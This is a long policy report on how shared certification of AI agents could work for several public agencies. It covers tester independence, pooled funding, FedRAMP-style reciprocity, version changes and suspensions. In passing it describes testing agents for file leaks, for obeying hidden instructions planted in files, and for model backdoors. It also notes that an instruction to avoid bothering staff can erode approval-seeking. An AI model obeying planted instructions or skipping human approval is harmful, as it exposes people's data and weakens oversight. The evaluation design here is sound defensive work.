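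About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

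The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. This was because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under one and a half times.

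The researchers tested the four parts together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but the results offer hints about two of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. The researchers argue that the parts need each other, because higher pay without checks gives auditors no reason to be accurate, and checks do little if a lenient auditor can still win customers.

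They put the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures tentative. The scheme also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI vendor that can choose its tester has the same reason as a textile factory to prefer a lenient one, and the tester has the same reason to oblige.

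The measurements are harder to carry over to AI. Auditors and colleges measured particles with the same equipment at the same chimney, against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI evaluation has no such agreed measure, and Anka Reuel, who studies it at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from models to whole systems adds more sources of variation.

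Even with a perfect scoring rule, honest testers can disagree by chance. In the invented data test, an agent passes if it leaks in no more than one of 473 files. An agent with a true leak rate of 0.5% will pass about 32% of the time. If two honest testers each give it 473 different files of equal difficulty, one will pass it and the other will fail it about 43% of the time (2 × 0.32 × 0.68). A body that punished testers whenever a second test gave a different verdict would punish honest testers and soon lose them.

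A tester can record everything a software agent does, which isn't possible with smoke. If the tester keeps complete records, a second person can score the same run, and any disagreement will then be about the scoring rather than the luck of which files were drawn. A full rerun also needs the exact version of the agent from the first test, and vendors often change their agents within weeks.

Far fewer testers are qualified than auditors were in Gujarat, where 42 firms took part in the first year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can yet assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. The six agencies would have more candidates, because testing an office agent is easier than testing a model for weapons risks. But drawing lots among two or three testers gives less protection than drawing among 42.

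Learning a complex product also takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client is expensive, as it is with a company's accounts. The same is probably true of an agent that connects to a hospital's records and email.

The agencies also cannot cut off a vendor's electricity; they can only refuse to buy. Vendors will respond to what the agencies do with the test results, as the factories did. If the agencies keep buying agents that narrowly fail, mainly the worst vendors will improve in response to honest testing.

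### What accreditation can and cannot do

Accreditation is the mildest remedy, because the vendor still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers, came out in 2025. According to CEPA, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited the British Standards Institution in January 2026 to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, making it the first certifier under the UKAS scheme. Buyers can now use accreditation to check that a certifier is competent to audit how a vendor manages AI.

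That accreditation does not cover tests that count how often an agent leaks a file. For those tests, the agencies could use ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, under which an accreditation body assesses a laboratory for particular methods. The requirements body would have to publish its methods first so that the accreditation body could assess the laboratory against them.

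Britain considered accrediting AI testers more widely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for checking AI, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but noted that independent firms were a fairly small part of it. Under one option, UKAS would have assessed the independent firms for competence and impartiality. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* says the main drawback is a shortage of technical standards to assess them against. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the government's conclusion that the market was too young for general requirements on firms' practices and skills.

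The government decided to develop the profession first. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, it has set up a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information testers need from vendors. It also promised a fund for new testing methods. This order is reasonable for a whole national market, but the six agencies have an easier task because they only need testers who can run a handful of specified tests.

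California has gone further with two laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029. Auditors cannot check their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier called independent verification organisations.

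The second law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verification organisation take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but an organisation that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the company, which can pay the agreed fee for a harsh report and then choose somebody else next time.

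Gujarat's rules included many such safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, made audit firms leave a plant after three years, and could strike off an auditor for a false report. The auditors who reported most of their readings as just under the pollution limit were working under all of these rules. Accreditation is still useful for keeping out incompetent testers, but the agencies shouldn't expect it to prevent false reports.

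### Licensed verifiers and the case against them

Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed the idea behind California's higher tier in 2023, before the law existed. Governments would license private regulators for AI and set the outcomes they wanted. The regulators would work out how to achieve those outcomes and compete for AI companies as clients. The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar plan in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. Licensed organisations would write technical criteria and verify the models of companies that volunteer. A model would lose its certificate if it no longer met the criteria, and organisations would have to stay independent of industry to keep their licences.

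Supporters expect competition to produce better tests faster than a government office could. They also want to reward companies for taking part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version of the bill that would have protected the maker of a certified model from civil lawsuits over harm the model caused. The final law dropped this protection. It treats an audit as relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive, and does not require any company to have one.

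Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks the plan would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies, which also had government approval. A verifier's clients want certificates quickly and cheaply, so it will do the minimum the government demands. Any penalty for leniency would come years later and would probably be small. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its accountants paid a fine of just $745,000. Governments have also avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

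Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random, which was part of the proposed solution for credit ratings. But he argues that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

The best reply is that random assignment removes only competition for clients. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the scheme than it had places for, and in the second year auditors in the scheme competed for accuracy bonuses. A public body could likewise give more assignments to testers who do well on rechecks. Scholl is right that this rewards using existing tests carefully more than inventing new ones, so the body would have to pay for invention separately, for example with a prize for any tester who finds a serious failure that the current tests miss.

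This reply keeps licensed testers but gives up much of the market that Fathom describes, because vendors would no longer choose their verifier. Fathom may accept some limits, since its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* welcomes a framework that calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

### Paying from a common pool

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes ending the commercial tie between AI companies and their testers. Leading companies would pay into a fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. On 2025 figures, that would be $10 million to $50 million for each large company, similar to what big American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to stop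 assessing a company after a set period.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists supports a pool that governments would also pay into, and that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment.

The main arrangements differ in what a tester has to do to get more work:

| | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | How a tester gets more work |
|---|---|---|---|
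| Accredited tester, ordinary market | The vendor | The vendor | By pleasing vendors |
| Licensed verifier (Fathom) | The vendor, from a licensed list | The vendor | By pleasing vendors without losing its licence |
| Pooled fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | The fund | AI companies, through the fund | By satisfying the fund |
| Gujarat's new rules | Chance, among certified auditors | A central pool | By staying accurate enough to remain in the scheme |

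With a pooled fund, testers don't depend on any single company for money, but they still depend on the industry. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which the companies created, should provide the initial funding. Companies could also stop paying after a bad result, so the fund would work better if a government made the payments compulsory, or if large buyers refused to deal with companies that did not contribute.

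The six agencies already avoid part of this problem because they pay for the shared tests themselves, and the levy agreement requires vendors to admit whichever tester the body sends. A tester therefore cannot lose access by failing a product.

### Which tests a government should run itself

Some tests may be too sensitive for any private tester. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the auditors saw sensitive information, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private firms did most of the work for radio devices and company accounts, where there are many more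 products or firms to check.

They turn this into three steps. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, using the factors above. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it, or could build that capacity efficiently. The third is to use those answers to decide which kind of auditor is suitable. Under these steps, a tester chosen by the vendor is acceptable only where people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.

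For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests need access to a model's inner workings or to secret information. Private testers, under public supervision, could run standard question-and-answer tests and audit a company's management and most of its security. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this work.

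The study describes what governments do but does not measure whether it works. For example, private auditing is the normal arrangement for listed companies' accounts, yet it failed to catch the fraud at Enron. The recommendations cover AI models and the companies that develop them, but not finished products such as office agents.

The three steps are still a useful guide for the six agencies. A private tester can run the invented data test, because the method is public, the files are disguised and the tester only needs to use the agent as an official would. But a search for hidden backdoors in the underlying model needs deep access, and a careless tester could reveal a backdoor to attackers. The agencies should ask a government institute to do this search and accept its answer, even if they can see only a summary.

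The choice of testers also depends on their skills. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed what employers do. Jefferson Public Radio reports that CDT's guidelines for policymakers call for expertise in fields from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health, and for a look at the incentives inside AI companies. Few small testers will have all of this expertise, so the body could accredit each one only for the tests it can do well, and let two testers split the work on a product.

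CDT's Matt O'Shaughnessy also told the station that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. The same could happen when buyers require one. This is another reason to keep the exploratory tests, where vendors lose less by cooperating.

### Making a false report unprofitable

Suppose that passing a bad product earns a tester $200,000 in extra business from a grateful vendor. The body rechecks 10% of reports, and a recheck catches 80% of the false ones. All these numbers are invented. The chance of getting caught is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, so the penalty P has to satisfy

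0.08 × P > $200,000, which means P > $2.5 million.

This assumes that the tester keeps the $200,000 either way and cares only about its average profit. A penalty of $2.5 million is more than three times what FTX's accountants paid, and a small testing firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Raising the fine beyond what the firm can pay would not deter it any further.

The body can do better by changing the other numbers. If it assigns the testers, a vendor can no longer reward leniency by hiring the tester again. Other rewards remain, such as a job for somebody on the team or a contract for different work, but they are probably smaller. Suppose assignment cuts the gain to $20,000:

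| Share of reports rechecked | Penalty needed if leniency earns $200,000 | Penalty needed if it earns $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 million | $250,000 |
| 20% | $1.25 million | $125,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 100% | $250,000 | $25,000 |

Excluding a tester from future work might then be a sufficient penalty. If four testers share the ten products, each earns an average of $250,000 a year. If a fifth of that is profit, a six-year exclusion costs a tester $300,000. That is more than any penalty in the right-hand column, but it is enough in the middle column only if the body rechecks all or nearly all reports.

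But the threat of exclusion has to be believable. With only four testers, the body may be reluctant to exclude one, just as governments have been reluctant to destroy a large accounting firm. It should therefore keep at least one more accredited tester than it needs. It should also recheck quickly. The colleges in Gujarat usually rechecked within about ten days, whereas the rating agencies' mistakes took years to come to light.

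### Four testers for ten products

The body can afford to recheck every report because it can rescore the records without running the test again. Suppose an agent leaks in six of the 473 files, and the tester reports only one leak so that the agent passes. If a checker rescored 130 randomly chosen files, there would be an 80% chance that they included at least one of the five hidden leaks. At an invented cost of $40 a file, rescoring would cost $5,200 a report, or $52,000 a year for all ten products.

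Rescoring cannot catch a tester that showed the vendor the files beforehand or set up an unusually easy test, so the body should also pick one product at random each year and have somebody repeat the whole test, for another $100,000. A university laboratory that does no first-round testing for the body could do both jobs, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

If the checker scores a file differently, the tester should have a chance to explain, because honest people will sometimes disagree about whether a message contained personal data. The body should treat a report as false only if the appeal panel finds that no reasonable reading of the scoring rule supports it, and it should handle ordinary carelessness through pay. Under Gujarat's scale, with four testers and an average fee of $100,000, the two most accurate would get about $117,000 per product, the third $89,000 and the last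 $78,000. With so few products a year, the body should rank testers by how often they agree with the checker on individual files, since comparing ten verdicts would mostly reward luck.

The body assigns testers by lot. Before each draw, it excludes any tester that has worked for the vendor in the past two years, or whose staff have applied for a job there or received an offer. This covers some of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own standard. A tester stays with a product for two years, so that it doesn't have to learn a new system for every test, and then a different tester must take over.

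Vendors will want to veto a tester, sometimes for good reasons, such as the tester's contract with a competitor or record of losing confidential files. But if each vendor could strike one name without explanation, all ten might strike the strictest tester, which would then get no work. A vendor should have to give its reasons in writing, and the appeal panel should decide.

The rescoring and the repeated test cost $152,000 a year, or about $25,000 for each agency. With that added, each agency spends slightly more than the $1 million a year it would spend doing all its testing alone.

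## Putting certificates into contracts and keeping them current

Once a tester's report passes rescoring, the body certifies one version of one agent. The six invented agencies then have to decide how much the certificate should count when they buy. They also need a rule for handling changes to the product, which the vendor may make only weeks later.

### Four ways to use a certificate

The strictest option is to make the certificate a condition of bidding. This protects buyers who cannot judge a product themselves and gives vendors a strong reason to seek certification, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted something similar for federal AI contracts. But if only two of ten vendors hold certificates, those two can raise their prices. Agencies also cannot choose an uncertified agent that did better in their own trials.

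Under a 2024 policy from the White House budget office (OMB), agencies can make authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud services, a condition of award only if enough vendors can compete or a legal exception applies (OMB's *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process*). Asking for the certificate at award instead of at bidding also helps small vendors, because they can bid while testing is still under way. EU purchasing law goes further by requiring buyers who ask for a certificate to accept an equivalent one, and to consider other proof from a vendor that could not get a certificate in time through no fault of its own.

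An agency can instead give certified products extra points. Suppose it awards up to 50 points for quality, 10 for a certificate and 40 for price, with the cheapest bid getting all 40 and the others proportionally fewer. An uncertified agent would then beat a certified one of equal quality if it were more than 25% cheaper. A points system lets more vendors compete, but it also lets a low price make up for a missing safety test.

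Under a presumption, the agency assumes a certified agent meets the baseline unless it has a specific reason for doubt. An uncertified vendor can still compete by proving in another way that its agent meets the baseline. This leaves the agency more room for judgement, but somebody has to assess the alternative proof, and most purchasing offices lack the skill. The agencies could ask the certification body to do it.

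The mildest option is to treat the certificate as information. This excludes nobody, but buyers can easily ignore it, as many ignored the Orange Book's grades.

The six agencies should probably start with a presumption, because few products will have certificates in the first year. Once four or more vendors hold a certificate, the benefits agency and the hospital group could make it a condition of award for agents that handle sensitive files. The transport authority could treat it as information when buying an agent that only answers timetable questions.

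### One review for every agency

FedRAMP is the best evidence on reciprocity, where one buyer accepts a certificate or test result obtained for another. OMB set it up in 2011 and GSA runs it. Under the usual procedure, a cloud vendor hires an accredited assessor to test the service's security and write a report. An agency that wants the service reviews the evidence and signs an authorisation if it accepts the remaining risk. The FedRAMP office then checks the package and lists the service. A second agency can read the same package and sign its own authorisation without repeating the tests.

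Agencies reuse these packages. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 390 uses of FedRAMP authorisations by the 24 largest agencies in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. There were 300 authorised services by then, so each had about five uses on average, including the first.

The savings are harder to measure. Eight vendors told GAO that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million, but they counted different things. One reported about $367,000 for the assessor alone, while a small firm's $3 million included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Agencies that sponsored a vendor estimated their own costs at $12,000 to $706,000. GAO concluded that OMB could not tell from such data whether it was meeting its goal of reducing costs. The six agencies should agree on which costs to count before they issue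 the first certificate.

Some agencies kept their own authorisation processes, so vendors with one agency's approval had trouble getting another's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023). This is understandable because each agency remains legally responsible for its own security. The official who signs an authorisation may be blamed for a breach but gains little by sparing a vendor a second review. Nine other agencies reported using unauthorised services in late 2022, although OMB required authorisation. GAO attributed this partly to OMB's weak monitoring.

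The scheme was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) admits that final authorisations were taking more than a year, and at times almost two. In 2024 the government closed one of the two routes to authorisation before its replacement was ready. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that this created a bottleneck and left vendors who had already invested in the process unsure how to proceed.

Delays and costs left buyers with fewer choices. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), officials from 15 of the 24 agencies reported difficulty finding authorised services. Eleven of these agencies had abandoned or significantly delayed purchases because a vendor could not or would not go through FedRAMP. The housing department was partway through buying from an authorised vendor when the vendor gave up its authorisation because it was too expensive to maintain, and the department had to start again. The same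 could easily happen to small buyers of AI agents, so a contract should oblige the vendor to keep its certificate for the whole term.

### What the law and the redesign changed

Congress put FedRAMP into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* (2023), an agency must check whether a service already has an authorisation, use the existing assessment as far as practicable, and presume that the assessment is adequate (the "presumption of adequacy"). The agency can ask for more if it has a "demonstrable need". If it finds the existing evidence seriously deficient, it must put its reasons in the package, where other agencies can read them. These provisions expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

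The presumption took years to reach daily practice. OMB issued its policy in July 2024 and gave agencies 180 days to align their policies with it. Since July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has barred agencies from demanding extra material from a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP.

In March 2025 FedRAMP also began a redesign called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with evidence that software can check. Vendors no longer need an agency to sponsor them. FedRAMP (2025) reported in July that it had authorised more than 100 services in six months, compared with fewer than 350 in the previous ten years. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reports that the total had passed 500 by the spring of 2026.

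GSA (2025) says that authorisation times fell from more than a year to about five weeks. This probably overstates the gain, because FedRAMP's own post gives five weeks as the typical time for its review alone, after the vendor has prepared and the assessor has finished. The new 20x design doesn't explain most of the growth in authorisations. Only four services had 20x pilot authorisations in July 2025, out of 118 authorisations that fiscal year, and the first full 20x Class C certification came in November 2026. FedRAMP got faster mostly by clearing its queue on the old route, and a new body can do the same without a new design.

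FedRAMP is handling this transition more carefully than the one in 2024. The old route will take new applications until 11 June 2027, nine months after the new one opened fully (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). All the rules are now in one place for the first time (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). They become mandatory in January 2027, and vendors that do not adapt will lose their certification (FedRAMP, *Updating to 2026 Rules*).

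According to its change log, FedRAMP (2026) stopped showing the public how many agencies reuse each authorisation in July 2026, which makes the scheme harder to judge. The shared body should publish the equivalent number for every certificate, because it is the simplest measure of whether reciprocity works.

Reciprocity is also harder between levels of government. GovRAMP, a similar scheme for American state and local governments, is still asking for a fast track to FedRAMP recognition. The six agencies answer to different governments too, so each should commit in the founding agreement to accept the shared certificate.

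### The EU's model clauses

European buyers can use model contract clauses for AI, which a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published in 2023 and revised in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A buyer attaches them to its ordinary contract, which still has to cover price, liability and intellectual property.

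Under the full version, the vendor must manage risks, use suitable data, supply documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The vendor must also allow audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions. The system must reach agreed levels of accuracy, robustness and security. The clauses leave the buyer and the vendor to set those levels in annexes.

Critics object that the clauses rest on technical standards, of which only the one on quality management is available so far. A buyer that does not know how accurate a system should be will probably copy the vendor's figure into the annex, and the contract will then require only what the vendor already does.

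A shared body could supply the missing figures for the harms on its list. For example, the security annex could cite a specific edition of the body's data test and require the share of files in which the agent obeys hidden instructions to be below 1%. The parties would still have to agree on terms for subjects the baseline leaves out, such as the quality of the training data.

### When an agency wants more than the baseline

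The additions that the charter allows need their own rules, because they could bring back the repeated reviews that FedRAMP was supposed to end.

An agency that wants to add to the baseline should explain why in writing before it asks for bids. It should state the task, what the baseline misses and how a tester would check the addition. "Our letters contain psychiatric diagnoses, and somebody could lose their job over a single leak" might be a good enough reason, but "We handle sensitive data" would not be, because the baseline already covers sensitive data. A senior official outside the purchasing team should sign the explanation, much as FedRAMP requires a decision by the agency's head or a delegate.

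The body publishes the addition and the reason for it within a week, so vendors can prepare and other agencies can copy the wording instead of writing their own version. The body cannot veto an addition, but it can publish its disagreement.

Every addition comes up for review once a year. If three or more agencies have made nearly the same addition, the body puts it through the entry test for the baseline. An addition that only one agency needs can stay in that agency's contracts if the agency justifies it again. Agencies drop all other additions.

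Suppose each of the six agencies makes four additions, and testing one addition on one product costs $2,000. Testing all 24 on ten products costs $480,000 a year, which the agencies pay from their budgets for local tests. The review finds that nine of the additions are versions of the same three ideas, and these become three baseline requirements. The agencies drop six more and keep nine. Each product now goes through 12 extra tests instead of 24, which saves $240,000 a year. Writing the three requirements costs $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total, which the savings cover within a year.

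### Why certificates age

An AI agent consists of a model, the instructions the vendor gives it, and the tools and data it can reach. The vendor can change any of these without changing the product's name, and each change can affect how the agent behaves. A new model may follow a hidden instruction that the old one ignored. An agent that could only draft letters can leak a file once the vendor connects it to email. One added sentence telling the agent to finish every task without bothering staff may make it less likely to ask for approval.

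Small vendors often rent their model from a larger company, which may update or withdraw it on its own schedule. A certificate also becomes less reliable over time when the product stays the same, because attackers find new tricks and the agencies give the agent new kinds of work. The body should therefore let every certificate expire after a year, and it needs a rule for deciding when a change makes a certificate unreliable before then.

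### Which changes need a new test

To keep services safe, FedRAMP used to make vendors ask permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) acknowledges that this rule was one of the largest incentives to build separate versions for government customers. A separate version can fall behind the commercial one, so the rule could leave agencies with older software.

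Under the new rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a vendor's reporting duties depend on the kind of change. Vendors do not report routine maintenance, but they report "adaptive" changes, such as a larger than usual set of new features, within ten business days after finishing them. They announce "transformative" changes, such as replacing a critical supplier, at least 30 business days ahead, confirm the final plan at least ten business days ahead, and report again afterwards. Only a move to a different certification class needs a completely new assessment.

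The body can copy this structure but not all of its categories. FedRAMP treats adding a model to an approved AI service as adaptive if no customer data goes to a new service. That suits a data security scheme, but for a scheme about behaviour, a new model is among the biggest changes a vendor can make. The notice period of thirty business days would not work well either, because some vendors will finish a whole update in those six weeks.

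The six agencies could use this invented rule:

| Change | Examples | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A security patch, more servers | Record it |
| Minor | A new file format, or reworded instructions that leave the agent's permissions alone | Notify the body and the agencies on release |
| Major | A new version of the same model, a new tool, access to another database | Give ten working days' notice and pass a partial retest |
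| New product | A model from another maker, a new kind of work, permission to act without approval | Get a new certificate |

A partial retest repeats only the tests whose results the change could affect. If the vendor connects the agent to a calendar, the tester reruns the data test and the test for unauthorised actions, but can skip the test of whether the agent reports its work truthfully. A new model version affects nearly everything, so the tester runs the full data test and a shorter version of every behavioural test.

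Vendors classify their own changes and will be tempted to call a major change minor. FedRAMP requires them to keep a record of each decision, which it can inspect. The certification body can do the same, and can also run 100 old test files through the agent after every minor update. If the update has raised the leak rate to 5%, there is a 99% chance that at least one file leaks. If the rate has risen only to 1%, the chance is 63%. The check reliably finds serious damage but can miss smaller increases, so it cannot replace a retest.

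Retests also need fresh files. The body could write two spare sets of 473 files a year, for $94,600 in total, and use them for every vendor's partial retests, which is enough for two retests per product. At $25,000 each, twenty retests would cost $500,000. Together, the files and retests would add about $99,000 to each agency's yearly bill. Retesting everything after every update would cost far more. If ten vendors each updated every six weeks, or about nine times a year, full tests at $100,000 each would cost $9 million a year.

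### Twelve weeks to certify, six weeks between updates

Suppose a vendor submits version 1 for certification on its release day and releases an update every six weeks. If certification takes 12 weeks, version 3 is on sale when the certificate arrives, so the certified version is already two updates behind. In general, the number of updates it is behind equals the certification time divided by the time between updates, rounded down.

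If every update needs a new certificate, the vendor's certified version is always behind its latest one. For example, the vendor submits version 3 in week 12 and gets the certificate in week 24, when version 5 comes out. Until then, the agencies must use version 1 without the later improvements, or use an uncertified version.

Under the tiered rule, suppose that versions 2, 4 and 5 contain only minor changes and version 3 has a new version of the model. A partial retest takes two weeks:

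| Week | Newest version | Latest certified version if every update needs a new certificate | Latest certified version under the tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | None | None |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 24 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The certificate for version 1 covers version 2 as soon as that version is issued, because the changes were minor. The agencies move to version 3 two weeks later and stay up to date after that.

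A typical later year might bring six minor updates, two major ones and one that amounts to a new product. The newest version would wait two weeks for certification after each major update and 12 weeks after the one that amounts to a new product, so the certificate would cover it for at least 36 weeks, or about 70% of the year. Under the stricter rule, the certificate would never cover the newest version. Vendors could avoid the two-week waits by giving the tester each major update before its release.

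Faster certification would have limited benefit. If it took five weeks, version 1 would still be the newest when the certificate arrived, but a newer version would come out a week later.

The contract should require the vendor to keep the last certified version running, with security patches, during the longer wait for the new version to pass. If the model's maker withdraws the old model, the agencies can temporarily limit the agent to drafting messages for an official to send.

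### Monitoring, suspension and appeal

Monitoring depends first on messages reaching someone. In 2025, FedRAMP's messages about an emergency directive failed to reach cloud vendors because inboxes and ticketing systems were badly maintained. FedRAMP (2026) now requires vendors to deal with its messages promptly and tests whether they do. The body should also send a test message every quarter.

The agencies also have to watch their own systems. In June 2026 GAO made 12 recommendations to three agencies that had not fully implemented key practices for cloud security. In the invented case, each agency would report any suspected leak or unauthorised action to the body within three days, so the other five could look for the same fault.

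A failed retest should only stop the agencies from moving to the new version, not suspend the certificate of the version already in use. Even a good agent has an 8% chance of failing the data test by bad luck, so one that takes it three times a year has more than a one in five chance of failing at least once.

Suspension requires stronger evidence, such as a confirmed leak in real use that the vendor cannot quickly fix, or a major change that the vendor concealed. GSA's clause lets GSA suspend a system at any time, but a shared body needs narrower grounds because its decision affects six buyers at once. The director could suspend a certificate immediately, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless the appeal panel confirmed it. During a suspension, no agency could sign a new contract for the agent. Agencies already using it would decide whether to switch it off or restrict it, because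 a sudden stop at the benefits agency might delay people's payments.

The vendor could end the suspension by fixing the fault and passing a partial retest. After 90 days without a fix, the body would withdraw the certificate. FedRAMP's public list now marks services that are "in remediation" or under a corrective action plan, and the body's list should show similar warnings and give the reasons for them.

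A vendor could appeal against a suspension, a withdrawal or the body's decision that a change was major. The panel should answer within ten working days, since a small vendor could lose most of its sales while it waits. If the panel upholds a suspension and the fault could still harm people, the suspension should stay in force during any further appeal.

Emergencies need an exception. If a vendor discovers that attackers are exploiting its agent, it should release the fix at once, notify everybody the same day and complete any retest afterwards. FedRAMP allows this even for transformative changes.

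### Waivers

Sometimes no certified product can do the job. Suppose the hospital group needs an agent that can read handwritten referrals, and the only one that can has no certificate. If the rules forbid the purchase outright, the group may buy it anyway without telling anyone.

OMB's policy lets agencies try a new cloud service for up to 12 months under a temporary authorisation. The trial must then end unless the vendor is on its way to a full authorisation. The body could offer a waiver on the same terms. The head of the hospital group would sign it, name the requirements that the agent has not met, and say what the hospital will do instead, such as having a nurse approve every message. The body would publish the waiver but could not refuse it, because each agency decides what to buy.

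The body should also count the waivers for each requirement. If four of the six agencies waive the same requirement within a year, the requirement may be too strict or the testers may be too slow, and the board should find out which before renewing it.
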